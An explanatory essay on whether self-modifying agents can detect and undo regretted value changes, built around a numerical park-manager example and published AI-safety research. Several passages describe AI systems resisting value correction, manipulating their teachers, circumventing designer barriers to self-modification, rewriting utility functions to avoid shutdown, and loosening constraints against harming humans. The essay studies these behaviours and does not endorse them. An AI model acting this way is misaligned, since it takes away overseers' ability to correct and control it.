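# Regretted value changes in self-modifying agents: whether they are correctable errors, and what incoherent drift would show

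## What it means for an agent to regret a change in its values

A self-modifying agent is a system that can alter the parts of itself that decide what it does. These parts may include its values, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. The agent regrets a change in its values if it now judges that the change should not have happened, whether or not it chose the change. Philosophers and computer scientists who study such agents disagree about how much weight this judgement deserves. An agent that regrets a change seems to have found a mistake, and its ability to modify itself seems to put it in a good position to correct that mistake. But the change also shaped the agent that is now judging it, and if the change was extensive enough, the agent may see nothing wrong with it.

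### Values, and what it is to change them

"Wants" is a loose word for a program. It is usually made precise with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score; the agent then takes the action with the highest expected score. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) score each moment of an agent's history between 0 and 1 and add up the scores, giving later moments less weight.

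Take an agent that manages a park. (It is only an illustration, and the numbers are made up.) The agent scores each plan as

w × wildlife + (1 − w) × visitors

where w is the weight it puts on wildlife. It has two plans to choose from.

| Plan | Wildlife | Visitors | Score at w = 0.8 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Q | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The agent chooses P at w = 0.8 and Q at w = 0.5. The plans tie when w is 7/13, or about 0.54. The last two columns describe the same park and differ only in the agent's values.

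Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own program, including its values. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) lists five components that an agent might change: the hypotheses it can represent, its method of updating them, its memory, its reward or utility function, and a layer that decides which edits to itself it will accept. Everitt and colleagues use a simpler model in which every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects either the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself selects the one it already has. The park agent could change its policy by adding a rule to choose Q on Mondays while keeping w at 0.8, or it could change its utility function by setting w to 0.5 and then choose accordingly. Ordinary learning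 is not self-modification in either sense, because an agent that gets better at predicting what wetlands do for birds is still following the program it started with.

Crude versions of self-modifying agents already exist. In one experiment in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents could edit a written statement of their own values at each round of work and carry the edits forward. On a preliminary reading, the statements grew longer and more specific to the task. The experiment was not designed to test whether a sentence in an agent's instructions is a value in the full sense, something the agent wants for its own sake.

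Value drift is change in an agent's values that builds up over time without the agent having decided on the result. Dakara (2024), in *Value Drift*, a short entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, uses the term a little more loosely, for changes in the goals of a person or an AI system that are often unintended. Drift can be hard to see from outside. Suppose w slides from 0.8 to 0.5 in thirty steps of 0.01. The agent keeps choosing P for the first twenty-six steps, so anyone watching its choices would see no change until it switches to Q at the twenty-seventh.

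### New facts and new values

Many apparent changes in values are only changes in beliefs about the facts. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. An intelligent agent will constantly revise its instrumental goals as it learns. If the park agent discovers that the new wetland in plan P will dry out, so that P gives wildlife 3 instead of 10, then P's score at w = 0.8 falls to 2.8 and the agent switches to Q. Its values haven't changed, but the switch looks the same from outside as the one that follows when w drops to 0.5, and it may never be possible to tell from behaviour alone which of the two took place. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for an agent unable to modify itself, any pattern of behaviour is optimal under some utility function.

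A goal can even depend explicitly on a fact nobody yet knows. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that wants one thing if the twin prime conjecture is true and another if it is false. A proof that settles the conjecture may reverse the agent's conduct, but the agent does not need to change its utility function, which already covered both cases.

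Parenthood provides examples of both a revised instrumental goal and a changed final value. In *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Goertzel recalls that at eighteen he expected never to have children, because they would take too much time from his research. He now has five and still has his research career. On the most natural reading, his goal of staying childless was instrumental and rested on a bad forecast. In Bostrom's example, somebody who does not particularly like children decides to have one, correctly predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. This person need not have learned anything surprising about children to acquire the new final value.

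The distinction is not always this clear. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor. Helping the poor began as a means of following God's word and became an end in itself. The paper suggests that this happens because a subgoal gains value of its own through long association with the goal it serves. It also separates drift in an agent's motivation from drift in its representation of the world, as when someone decides that "pets" ought to include cows and starts protecting cows. The park agent would undergo the second kind if it came to count people watching the park by webcam as visitors. Its scores would change even though its w stayed the same. It would be hard to say whether its values had changed, since that depends on whether the value attaches to the word "visitors" or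 to the people the word used to refer to.

An agent can also be learning what its values should be. If the park agent's final value is "give wildlife whatever weight the trustees want", then w is an estimate, and updating it on evidence doesn't change the agent's values, just as the news about the wetland didn't. But if the agent simply acts on its current w while its teachers overwrite it, its values do change. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, identifies a conflict in this case between learning future values and following current ones, which gives the agent a motive to manipulate the teaching. Everitt and colleagues similarly find that an agent that foresees the overwriting, and judges it by its current utility function, will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

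### What the agent regrets

Regret is most often about actions. White notes in *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent* that people feel it when looking back on their lives and can also anticipate it, and that it can concern past, present or future actions. An agent can regret an action without regretting a change in its values, or the reverse. With w now at 0.5, the park agent may regret choosing P last year, since Q was better by 0.5 on its present scores, yet be content with the change that led it to think so. Or it may regret the change but still think each choice it has made since was right given the values it had.

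In learning theory, "regret" has another meaning. It is the total score an agent would have earned by following the best fixed choice in hindsight, minus the total it did earn. If w stays at 0.8 and the agent mistakenly chooses Q on ten occasions, its regret is 10 × (8.4 − 5.0), or 34. The agent need not have any opinion about this shortfall. The calculation takes the scoring rule as given, so it cannot show whether changing the rule was a good idea.

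An agent that judges a change of values by the values the change gave it may have no reason to regret the change. The park agent at w = 0.5 prefers Q, and it chooses Q because of the change, so by its present scores the change was an improvement. If it cares only about wildlife and visitors, it has no reason for regret in the plain version of the example. It would need something more, and at least two things would suffice.

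One is a bad side effect of the change. Suppose the park's donors cared about wildlife and withdrew their money when they learned of the new weight, which lowered both plans' wildlife and visitor scores by 2 points each. The agent's best option is now Q, with wildlife 2 and visitors 7, which it scores at 4.5. If it had stayed at w = 0.8, it would have kept the donors and chosen P, which scores 6.0 even at w = 0.5, so the agent can regret the change by its new values alone.

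The other is a standard of revision, a preference about how one's own values should or should not change. Bostrom notes that an agent may have final goals about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. The park agent's standard might be that w should change only when the trustees approve. If a software fault lowers w from 0.8 to 0.5 but leaves the standard intact, the agent can prefer Q to P and still judge that the change should not have happened. Changing back would mean giving up a plan it scores at 6.5 for one it scores at 6.0, so it will do so only if the standard counts for more than that difference. If the fault also erases the standard, the agent no longer has a ground for regret.

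### Three senses of error

To call a change of values an error is to measure it against something, and writers on the subject do not always specify what.

The change may be a mistake by the earlier values. At w = 0.8, every choice of Q over P loses 3.4 points, so the agent that held that weight has good reason to call the move to 0.5 a mistake. But nearly any change of final values that affects behaviour is a mistake by the values it replaced, unless it brings some compensating advantage.

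A change in an agent's values may be wrong by its later values, as in the case of the donors or of the standard of revision that survives the change. An agent that regrets the change judges it wrong in this sense.

Or it may be wrong by a standard independent of both, such as the intention of the agent's designers or a moral truth about how much wildlife matters, if there are such truths. Suppose the correct weight is 0.65. The agent's two weights are equally far from it, but at 0.65 plan P scores 7.2 and Q scores 5.75, so only the earlier agent chooses correctly. Neither agent could discover this by comparing its past and present scores.

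An example that Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the independent standard. A man cares in the normal way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still be flawless at prediction and planning. If that is right, an agent could be wrong by an objective standard, and no amount of skill at getting what it wants would reveal the error.

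The senses are easy to confuse, partly because a common modelling assumption merges two of them. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its initial utility function, which tacitly assumes, as they acknowledge, that this function captures what the designers want. Under that assumption, a change is wrong by the agent's earlier values exactly when it is wrong by the designers' standard. Without that assumption, a change that the earlier agent would have resisted may be the correction its designers wanted.

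### Who approves of the change

An endorsed change is one that the agent approves of. Here too, it matters whether the agent is judging before or after the change, and which values it judges by. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing program that finds a bug in its interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the top score. An agent that rates the future by whatever utility function it will then have would make the replacement at once. An agent that rates the future by its present function would decline, since its later self would have no reason to win at chess. Approval by the earlier self means approval by the values it has before the change.

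The two selves can agree or disagree about a change, which gives four cases.

| | Later self approves | Later self disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier self approves** | Endorsed throughout. The agent lowers w to win the town's trust and gains land for the park. | Regretted. The agent lowers w to please a sponsor, who backs out; the park ends up poorer by the new values too. |
| **Earlier self disapproves** | Only the earlier self would reject it. A fault lowers w and erases the rule about the trustees; the agent now prefers Q and sees nothing wrong. | Regretted. A fault lowers w but the rule about the trustees survives, and the agent judges that the change broke it. |

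Miller and colleagues tell a fictional story that belongs in the top left corner. A machine that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will switch it off, and that they would not believe a bare promise to look after them. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give their wishes equal weight, because it expects this to produce more paperclips. Much later, it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips but no longer wants to. It even uses computing power to search for any hidden mechanism its earlier self might have planted to switch it back. The bargain works only if others can see at least part of the utility function and the machine has reason to care how they treat it. Still, the story shows that an agent's earlier and later selves can both approve of a change in its values.

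The standard example of the bottom-left case is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people, described in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Gandhi refuses the pill because he objects to killing now and foresees what he would do after taking it. If someone slips it into his food, he may wake up with no objection. The two bottom cases can start from the same fault, and in the park example they differ only in whether the standard of revision survived it.

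Drift complicates the table because there is no single earlier self. The agent at w = 0.51 might not mind a move to 0.5 that the agent at w = 0.8 would have resisted. If nobody noticed a change at the time, the earlier self never judged it, and we can only ask how it would have.

Three views of regretted changes start from these cases. The first is that regret marks an error that a self-modifying agent can always find and undo. Goertzel comes close to this view when he proposes repair processes that pull an agent back towards its goals, both after changes it chose and after damage it suffered. The second is that the dangerous changes are the ones the altered agent never regrets, because, as Arbital argues, a self-improving AI can be expected to correct its misunderstanding of physics but not its wish for paperclips. The third is that a change of values need not be an error, and that a disagreement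 between the earlier and later selves shows only that they want different things.

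## The case that a self-modifying agent can find and undo its value mistakes

A person who regrets having become less generous may spend years trying to change back. A self-modifying agent seems better placed to undo such a change, because it could in principle rewrite the part of its program that went wrong. The strongest form of the argument that the agent need not keep a regretted change has four premises.

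1. An agent regrets a past change to its values only if it still holds some standard by which the change was wrong.
2. An agent that holds such a standard has a reason to undo the change.
3. A self-modifying agent is able to undo it.
4. An agent that has a reason to do something, is able to do it and has no stronger reason against it will do it.
5. So a regretted change lasts only until the agent notices it.

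### What has to survive the change

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because regret is a judgement the agent makes with its current values and standards. Suppose a fault lowers the park agent's weight on wildlife, w, from 0.8 to 0.5 but leaves intact its rule that w should change only with the trustees' approval. Suppose also that the agent values obeying the rule at s points a year. By its present scores, it would lose 0.5 points a year by going back to plan P, so it restores the old weight whenever s is more than 0.5.

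When s is 0.3, the agent thinks the change broke a rule but leaves the change in place. A defender of the argument can exclude this case by counting only an overall judgment against a change as regret. The agent disapproves of how the change came about, but on balance it doesn't want it undone.

Premise 2 is harder to defend, because it holds only where undoing the change would also undo whatever made it regrettable. In the earlier example of the donors, the agent regrets the change by its new values alone, because the fall in w caused the park to lose its funding. If the donors will never come back, restoring w would only make the agent choose P at 4.0 over Q at 4.5, which it has a reason not to do. The trustees' rule does meet the condition, since a return to 0.8 puts the agent back in compliance.

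Without the donors and the rule, the agent simply has w at 0.5. Even if it has a complete log of the fault, including the old number, learning that it used to want something else gives it no reason to want that again. It has no regret, so the later premises do not apply. The argument depends on some standard surviving the change, and its defenders need grounds for expecting that one will.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

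The usual grounds come from goal preservation, the tendency of an agent to protect its present goals because its future self will act on whatever goals it then has. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, includes it among several "drives" of advanced AI systems, by which he means tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. An agent that is deciding whether to change its goals must judge by some goal, and the only one it has is the present one. A machine that wants paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks will ask, as Miller and colleagues put it, which goal leads to more paperclips. The old goal will usually win. (The argument treats dropping a goal as a kind of failure, which is open to challenge, since an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has the goal that goes unserved.)

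In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the same argument, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. That one change would turn everything it did afterwards against what it used to care about. Omohundro therefore expects an agent to deliberate carefully before it modifies itself, to study its own workings in detail, and to write out any goals that its designers left implicit in a complicated algorithm. These precautions would also help the agent repair mistakes, because once it has written out its goals, it can later check itself against them.

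Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity, and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than the drive to survive. A software agent that can copy itself or switch bodies has little reason to care whether a particular copy keeps running, as long as something continues to pursue its final goals. The tendency does not extend to instrumental goals.

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, has a form of goal preservation in its rules. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the machine can rewrite any part of its source code at any step, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that this applies to the utility function as well, so the machine can replace that function only if it proves the replacement useful according to the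 current one. Because a repair is also a rewrite, if an accident altered the utility function, the machine could restore the original only by proving that the restoration was useful according to the altered function.

Hibbard himself proves that an agent of a similar kind will leave its values alone. At each step, his agent picks an action together with the policy it will use at the next step. The value of a policy π after a history h is

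v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × (expected value, after π's chosen action, of π's chosen next policy)

where u is the utility function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Let π* be the policy that always picks the action and next policy with the highest value, and that keeps itself in the event of a tie. Suppose that after some history it would do strictly better by handing over to a different policy, π′. The advantage has to show up somewhere, so there must be some observation that the agent might receive next after which π′ makes a strictly better choice than π* would. But π* makes the best available choice after every history, by definition. So there can be no such π′, and π* never replaces itself. This is Hibbard's Proposition 4.

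The proof works because the same u scores both policies. It also assumes that the discount is constant, that the agent changes policy only for a strict gain, and that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program. The last assumption rules out most of the accidents that would call for repair. Hibbard acknowledges in his discussion that an agent may make a mistake or be unable to stop other agents from corrupting it.

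### Three ways to judge a rewrite

An agent's attitude to rewriting its values also depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three methods, which differ in which utility function the agent uses to score future events and which policy it expects to be following when they happen. In their model, the agent can modify itself in any way at any time.

The park agent can illustrate all three. It starts with w at 0.8. Each year it chooses a plan and can also choose its utility function for the following year. It can keep w at 0.8, set it to 0.5, or install a function that gives every outcome the top score of 10. Each year counts nine-tenths as much as the year before, so a score of 8.4 every year adds up to 84. An agent that gives everything a 10 has no reason to prefer either plan, so we assume it picks one at random each year, which scores 6.7 on average at the original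 weight. The table gives the total that each kind of agent would calculate for each option.

| Next year's utility function | Hedonistic agent | Ignorant agent | Realistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.8 (no change) | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| w = 0.5 | 65 | 84 | 53.4 |
| 10 for every outcome | 100 | 84 | 68.7 |

The hedonistic agent scores each moment by the utility function it is about to adopt, so it installs the function that always returns 10, much as the chess program did. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, always switching to the maximum-score function achieves the highest possible total, which is 1/(1 − γ) when the top score is 1. Even if the agent could change only w, it would raise w to 1, where P scores 10, rather than protect its concern for visitors. In the worst case, an agent that has installed the maximum-score function cares only about surviving to enjoy it, and may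 be hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues regard computer viruses as very simple agents of this type. The hedonistic agent would never regret the change, since its new function gives the top score to every history, including the one in which it made the change.

The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but expects to keep following its present policy whatever it does to itself. In its calculation, a rewritten park agent still chooses P every year. All three options therefore have a value of 84, so it may take any of them. The general theorem is that two policies that differ only in one act of self-modification have the same value for such an agent. It doesn't want to change its values, but it may do so by accident, or damage its own circuits. Designers are likely to end up with such an agent if they give it a world model in which its actions can never affect the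 agent itself.

The realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its altered self would behave. If it set w to 0.5, it would get 8.4 this year and then choose Q every year after, which is worth only 5.0 a year at the present weight. The total is 53.4, so it leaves w alone. For this kind of agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent may still edit itself in harmless ways, for example to save computing time. The result is stronger than Hibbard's because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's proposition shows only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent.

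Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates them with its current utility function. Their theorem also requires that the agent choose optimally from the start and that neither its beliefs nor its utilities depend on the modifications themselves. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to. It also does not stop the agent from tampering with the information it receives, as a chess program might if it altered the chessboard program to give a high reward without a win. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. The theorem adds that the agent's later policies will also do well by that function.

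The theorem's most important restriction for the repair argument is that it covers only changes an agent makes to itself. Suppose that a fault sets the realistic agent's w to 0.5 and that the agent has no rule about trustees. It now calculates that leaving w alone is worth 65 and that restoring it to 0.8 is worth 60.5 (6.5 this year and 6.0 in every later year). The same reasoning that would have kept w at 0.8 now keeps it at 0.5. Goal preservation gives an agent reason to prevent bad changes to its values, but it gives the agent just as much reason to keep a bad change once it has happened.

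It can still help the repair argument indirectly. A far-sighted agent with w at 0.8 knows that faults happen and that a future self at 0.5 won't repair itself on its own. It therefore has a reason to adopt a rule against unapproved changes, store backups, or set up a separate process that will restore w even if its later self objects. Of these, only the rule would produce regret. The separate process would repair the agent against its later wishes, which is closer to being corrected by someone else than to finding one's own mistake.

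The argument is much stronger when the change affects how the agent chooses but not its values. Suppose a fault gives the park agent a rule to choose Q on Mondays while w stays at 0.8. By its own values, the agent loses 3.4 points each time it follows the rule. It can delete the rule as soon as it notices this, provided enough of its decision-making still works to make the comparison. All of the agent's values count against this change. If the fault alters w instead, the agent needs some further standard to object to the change.

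### When an agent has good reason to change its values

An agent can change its values without making a mistake by the values it held at the time. In his talk, Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because an agent's utility function is physically stored in the world. One is a function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for the time its stored function has the value zero. Another is a function so large that the agent would save resources by deleting parts it never expects to use. Omohundro considers both unlikely. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent may add a desire for revenge to its utility function and reveal this to a potential attacker to make its threats credible.

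Bostrom makes a similar point about promises. An agent may lose valuable deals because others don't trust it to do its part, so it may adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let its partners verify this. It may also change its goals simply because others have preferences about what those goals should be. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds bleaker cases. A very poor system might accept payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals, and a system defeated in war might agree to keep only part of its original goals to avoid destruction.

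Miller and colleagues give the fullest account of these cases. They propose that an agent will want to change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve its present one better. This will usually require that others can see some of the agent's values and that the agent cares how they treat it, the same two conditions as in the paperclip machine's bargain with its programmers. They argue that changing values may itself be part of the best behaviour, so an agent could not always do as well by changing its other behaviour and keeping its values. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change what you want.

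Their simplest example is a promise. Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the agent promises her a reward for playing Nice. The agent would rather pay the reward and have Alice play Nice than pay nothing and have her play Mean. But once she has played Nice, it gains nothing by paying. Alice foresees this and plays Mean. If the agent visibly gives itself a strong aversion to breaking such promises, she can trust it, and it does better by both its old values and its new ones.

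The solution works only if the agent will not remove the aversion once Alice has made her move. An agent known to be able and willing to undo any change in its values would face the original problem again. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to worry about this, and to suspect a hidden program that will restore the agent's old values after some time. The altered agent would not want to switch back either, so it would use resources to guard against such a program, which makes the original change less worthwhile. So repair is not always good even for the earlier self, because the power to reverse a change that was meant to be binding would defeat its purpose.

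In another of their examples, a machine wants paperclips of any colour and expects to meet enemies. It visibly alters itself to hate green paperclips, so the enemies make green paperclips to hurt it. This increases the total number of paperclips, as the earlier self intended. The later self may well regret the change, since it brought about the thing it now hates. If it announced that it had changed back, the enemies would lose their motive for making more. The repair argument predicts that it will do so if it can, and perhaps it would. But the repair would be a mistake by the values it had when it made the original change.

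A series of changes can also go wrong when no single change does. In a longer example from Miller and colleagues, a machine that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks. As part of the deal, both rewrite their utility functions to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens them with war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their shared values, the extra thumbtacks will more than make up for having no paperclips. The first machine approved of each change at the time, but it ends up wanting to rid the universe of the paperclips it was built to produce.

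Miller and colleagues suggest a standard for revising values as the remedy. When the machine first changed its values, it should also have given itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. If it did the same at every change, it would accept a new utility function only if this was an improvement by its current utility function and all the earlier ones. This rule would give the agent what premise 1 requires, a standard that remains after the values it protects have been replaced. However, potential partners will be slower to trust an agent whose new commitments remain subject to its old values. An agent might also omit or weaken the rule to secure a bargain it badly needs.

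### What "always" requires

Suppose a standard survives and the agent regrets the change. To always be able to undo it, the agent must have a record of its old values, be able to detect that they have changed, have access to the part of itself that changed, and have enough resources for the repair. The world must also not have changed in ways that nobody can reverse.

Under the trustees' rule, an unapproved change counts as a mistake, but the rule doesn't specify what w used to be. An agent without a record might be able to ask the trustees, or it might have to guess. If its values consist of a few numbers in a file, it can easily keep many copies. It is much harder to keep a separate record of values implicit in the workings of a large program. The agent could save the whole program, but restoring the old copy would also discard whatever it had learned since. It might even have deleted part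 of its values on purpose, as in the storage cases, because it wrongly expected never to need that part. Even a perfect record may be useless if the agent's picture of the world has changed. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven and then discovers that heaven does not exist.

To detect a change, the agent has to compare its present values with something the change did not affect. Its memory may be too unreliable for this. The reformed paperclip machine remembers its past self as too unintelligent to have planted a mechanism for switching it back, but realises that its past self might have planted false memories. The agent's behaviour may not reveal the change either. In the earlier example of gradual drift, only a direct check of w would reveal the problem before the agent switched plans.

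Omohundro gives some reason to expect that a self-modifying agent could get access to its own code. If designers try to stop an intelligent system from rewriting itself, he argues, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. It might build a second agent to make the changes, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one and change that instead. But an agent that can get around a barrier may still be unable to find and edit a particular value. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model overestimates how freely agents can modify themselves. This is safe for their purpose, because an agent that would refrain from a harmful rewrite when it could make any rewrite will also refrain when it can make fewer. The same assumption is unsafe when the question is whether an agent can repair its values, since an agent that can modify itself less freely can also repair less.

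The agent must also want to repair the particular value that changed. A commenter on *Value drift threat models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks that in a deep neural network or a similarly messy agent, only the most central goal is likely to be stable under reflection, and even that isn't guaranteed. If so, such an agent might protect one goal but let others change and never try to restore them.

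An agent may clearly regret a change and still keep it, because undoing it would lose more than it gained. Suppose the park agent values obedience to the trustees' rule at 0.8 points a year. Restoring w would then bring a net gain of 0.3 points a year, or 3 points over the agent's whole future at the earlier discount. If the repair meant taking the agent offline for a season, at a loss of 4 points, the agent would keep the weight it regrets. This case is consistent with Premise 4, since the agent has a stronger reason against the repair, but it contradicts the conclusion that a regretted change lasts only until the agent notices it.

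The last requirement concerns the world outside the agent. Suppose plan Q involves draining a marsh, and the park agent follows Q for three years before it discovers the fault. By its old values, it has lost 3.4 points in each of those years. It then restores w to exactly 0.8. But the birds that bred in the marsh have died out, so plan P now gives wildlife only 6 instead of 10. The agent now scores P at 5.2 instead of 8.4, and it will go on losing 3.2 points every year. If the damage is a little worse, and P gives wildlife only 5, then P scores 4.4. This is less than Q's 5.0, so even after restoring its concern for wildlife, the agent continues with the plan that the fault led it to adopt.

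A defender of repair can reply that the agent should have checked earlier. If it had compared w with a trusted record before it drained the marsh, it would have caught the fault and the birds would have lived. This is good advice, but it changes the proposal, because the agent would need to check its values before every irreversible act instead of waiting for regret to prompt it. It would also have to recognise which acts are irreversible, and an agent whose concern for wildlife has already fallen may not count draining a marsh among them.

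## The case that drift is a problem even when the agent never regrets it

The case for repair starts with an agent that regrets a change to its values, but critics of that case worry more about an agent that doesn't. An agent can review a change to its values only after the change has happened, so it is the changed agent that does the reviewing. If the change also altered the agent's standard of revision, the agent will judge the change by the altered standard and approve it. If a fault lowers the park agent's w and also erases the rule about the trustees, the agent will find nothing wrong however often it examines itself.

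Holders of this view conclude that an absence of regret is no evidence that nothing went wrong. This is true if a fault always erases the rule that would detect it, and a little too strong otherwise. Suppose (the numbers are again made up) that a fault has lowered w in one park agent out of ten. If the rule always survives the fault, and an agent that still has the rule notices the breach nine times out of ten, then learning that an agent has no regret cuts the chance that it is faulty from 10% to about 1%. If half of the faults erase the rule, the chance falls to about 6%. If all of them do, faulty and sound agents are equally free of regret, and the chance stays at 10%. The value of the evidence depends on whether whatever changed the agent's values could also have changed its standard of revision. The agent can't easily find this out by introspection, because it would have to rely on the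 standard that is in doubt.

### Faults that intelligence does not correct

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in Arbital, calls the underlying problem a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom". A self-modifying AI has one when it could have any of several properties and would want to keep whichever it had. His main example is the utility function: Gandhi wants to keep objecting to murder, and a machine that wants paperclips wants to keep wanting them. The park agent's w is another example, since the agent would lose points, by the scores it held before the move, whether it went from 0.8 to 0.5 or back. Both versions of the agent have reflective stability, meaning that they choose to keep their values when they examine them, so we can't use their stability to determine which weight is right.

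Yudkowsky contrasts this with faults that a self-improving AI should correct without special effort from its designers, such as having trouble with general relativity, losing to humans at poker or crashing when it sees a picture of a dolphin. Nearly any goal gives the AI a reason to fix these. But a machine that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing is faulty only by our standards, and fixing the fault would serve none of its goals. He also says that a sufficiently intelligent AI will learn general relativity from the world, and can then find a simple definition for any concept that depends on it. But a concept that depends on what people value, such as a "bad side effect", may have no simple definition, however much the AI knows about its environment.

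He extends the point to an agent's decision theory (its method of choosing between actions) and its priors (the probabilities it starts from). A Bayesian agent wants its copies to have the same prior as itself, updated on the evidence. If that prior makes it give its money to any stranger who promises an enormous enough reward, a problem known as Pascal's mugging, learning more about the world may not fix the problem. This limits the earlier claim that an agent can easily correct a change in how it chooses. The park agent can delete a rule about Mondays because the rest of its decision-making counts against the rule, but it can't check its whole decision theory this way because it would use that theory to do the checking.

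None of this shows that an agent's values will drift. If anything, an agent that approves of its values will try to keep them. The argument depends on some way for values to change against the agent's wishes, or through small changes that the agent approves one at a time.

### How values might be lost between successors

In one scenario from a LessWrong post on threat models of value drift, Garrett Baker imagines an advanced AI whose training has left it with a thousand "shards of desire", one of which is exactly the right kind of concern for humans. The AI builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. Motives such as seeking power, making tools and becoming more intelligent reappear in each generation because the environment rewards them. Once the AI is powerful enough, nothing outside it rewards concern for humans, and each successor has a slightly different idea of what that concern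 involves. Eventually, only the motives that every successor has passed on are left.

An agent may also draw on different motives when it designs a successor than when it does its ordinary work. Baker compares this to people who care about fun but leave it out when they write moral philosophy and have to justify every thought. Or a few motives may have most of the influence and give the agent no reason to pass on the rest. Some values may also depend on how the agent thinks. Baker expects that anyone who turned a person into a superintelligence without caring about that person's values would probably destroy many of those values. These are conjectures, and Baker would not be surprised if these particular failures never occurred.

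Baker considers what an agent might do if it notices its values drifting. It might stop the process, or it might be unable to, like an addict trying to quit heroin. It might also call the shift correct moral reasoning, as our society does with the process that led it from accepting slavery to abhorring it. The addict case counts against the claim that an agent can always repair what it regrets. The case where the agent calls its drift moral reasoning is harder to deal with, because the agent may have a complete record of its old values and the power to restore them, and still see no reason to.

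But the comparison with slavery makes it harder to treat such an agent as obviously mistaken, because most of us think our society was right to call that change an improvement. An agent that has improved morally and one that has merely drifted could give the same account of themselves, so we would need some other way to tell them apart.

### A series of small pills

Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for $1 million. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander changes the offer so that each pill reduces Gandhi's reluctance to murder by only 1% and comes with $1 million, which he could give to charity. Gandhi might take five pills, because 95% of his original reluctance is the least he can be sure will keep him a pacifist in practice.

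But the Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth pill is already at 95%. He still doesn't want to be a murderer, but a fall to 90% bothers him less than it would have bothered the original Gandhi. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself 5 points lower and no further, he will keep taking pills, five at a time. After twenty rounds he has $100 million, no reluctance to murder, and no regrets. Each Gandhi approved of the pills he took, but that doesn't mean the original approved of the whole sequence. He approved of 95%, and the Gandhi at 95% approved of 90%, but the original did not approve of 90%.

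*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018), a LessWrong essay, applies the example to AI. An agent works faster if it loosens its adherence to some constraint, and it is confident that 95% of the original level is safe. The next version is equally confident about 95% of its own level, which is 90.25% of the original. In one case, the agent lowers its reluctance to hurt humans so that it can spend less time checking how its decisions might hurt them.

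One reply is that a competent agent would see where the pills were leading. A commenter on the essay argues that almost any AI will be fully committed to avoiding value drift, so its designers are under less pressure to solve the problem in advance. We can test this reply on the park agent. Suppose a sponsor offers it 0.2 points for each reduction of 0.01 in w, making the offers one after another on a single day until the agent refuses or comes to prefer plan Q.

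The first case is an agent that looks only one step ahead. It still chooses P at every weight down to 0.54, so those reductions lose it nothing. At 0.54 it scores P at 6.32 and Q at 6.30. The next reduction will make it switch to Q, but by its present scores this loses only 0.02 points a year, or 0.18 over its whole future at the earlier discount. It therefore accepts 0.2 points to go to 0.53. It has now accepted 27 such offers, worth 5.4 points in total, for a change that loses 30.6 points (84 − 53.4) by its original weight.

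An agent that also predicts its own later choices will stop before it switches to Q. At 0.55 it can see that if it takes one more payment, it will take the next one too. The two payments are worth 0.4 together, but switching to Q would lose 1.35 by its scores at 0.55, so it refuses. At 0.56 or above it can safely accept, because it knows it will refuse at 0.55. It ends the day with 25 payments and still chooses P. Its original self has nothing to object to, at least while these are the only two plans.

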